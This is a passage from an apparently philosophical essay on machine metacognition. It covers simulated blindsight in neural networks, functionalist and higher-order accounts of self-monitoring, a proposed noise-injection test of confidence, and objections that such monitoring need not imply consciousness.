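Webb and colleagues tried a similar intervention on a neural network that classified images and separately estimated its chance of being right. They imitated V1 damage by multiplying the activity in the first layer by 0.01. The network kept a high d', but its meta-d' fell to about 0, which resembles blindsight. The separate confidence output mattered to this result. In a two-label softmax classifier without one, multiplying the final raw scores by 0.01 would leave both the answers and AUROC2 unchanged, because every score would keep its sign and its place in the ranking.

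However, the simulated damage was in the first layer, far from the part that estimated confidence. A patient with V1 damage might similarly lose metacognition because the signals reaching a monitor are degraded, even if the monitor is intact. The simulation also doesn't show whether its low meta-d' has anything to do with experience. *Deflating inflation* makes this objection to Ko and Lau's earlier signal detection account of blindsight, which explains patients' criteria and confidence ratings but assumes, without argument, that these reveal visual experience.

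### What counts as monitoring

A functionalist, who defines mental abilities by what they do, can deny that monitoring requires a separate mechanism. On this view, monitoring is just the ability to discriminate one's own errors, and a system has that ability if its confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. Psychologists apply much the same standard to people and animals when they measure metacognitive sensitivity from behavior. It would be unfair to require a special internal part in machines but not in a rat that waits longer for a reward after a good decision.

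The rat uses its confidence, though, whereas a softmax probability may only select the label. A functionalist can reasonably require the score to affect what the system does next, for example by making it look again, ask for help or withhold an answer. A classifier that uses its softmax score in these ways is more plausibly monitoring itself than an otherwise identical one whose score only a researcher reads, even though both have the same AUROC2.

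Higher-order theorists also require a monitoring state to represent one of the system's own states. A softmax value of 0.9 for "dog" can represent something about the image, namely how likely it is to show a dog, without representing how likely the system's answer is to be right. These two probabilities are equal whenever the system answers "dog", so AUROC2 can't show which one the value represents.

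Adding noise inside a network can distinguish a confidence score based only on image features from one that also monitors the network's state. Suppose researchers add noise to a middle layer without changing the image, and the noise happens to strengthen the features that indicate a dog. A score based only on those features will rise. A monitor that also detects the noise should lower its confidence, because the network's state has become a less reliable guide to the image. This test is closer to the indicator in Butlin, Long and colleagues than any test that only compares right and wrong answers on ordinary images. A system could still pass by learning statistical signs of noise, and theorists would disagree about whether that amounts to representing its own state.

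Others accept that a system can monitor itself in this richer sense but deny that this makes it conscious. The review *Metacognition* notes that people sometimes adjust their behavior after an error without reporting that they noticed one, so some monitoring may occur without awareness. It also distinguishes what an experience is like from the ability to report it or act on it, and type-2 tasks test only that ability. Anil Seth, as Persaud reports, objects to GY's bets on more general grounds, arguing that no behavior can measure consciousness directly, so every measure needs an explicit theory to connect it to experience. Lau's theory makes that connection for signals that a monitor judges to be real, but someone who rejects the theory has no reason to treat even a perfect score on the noise test as evidence of consciousness.
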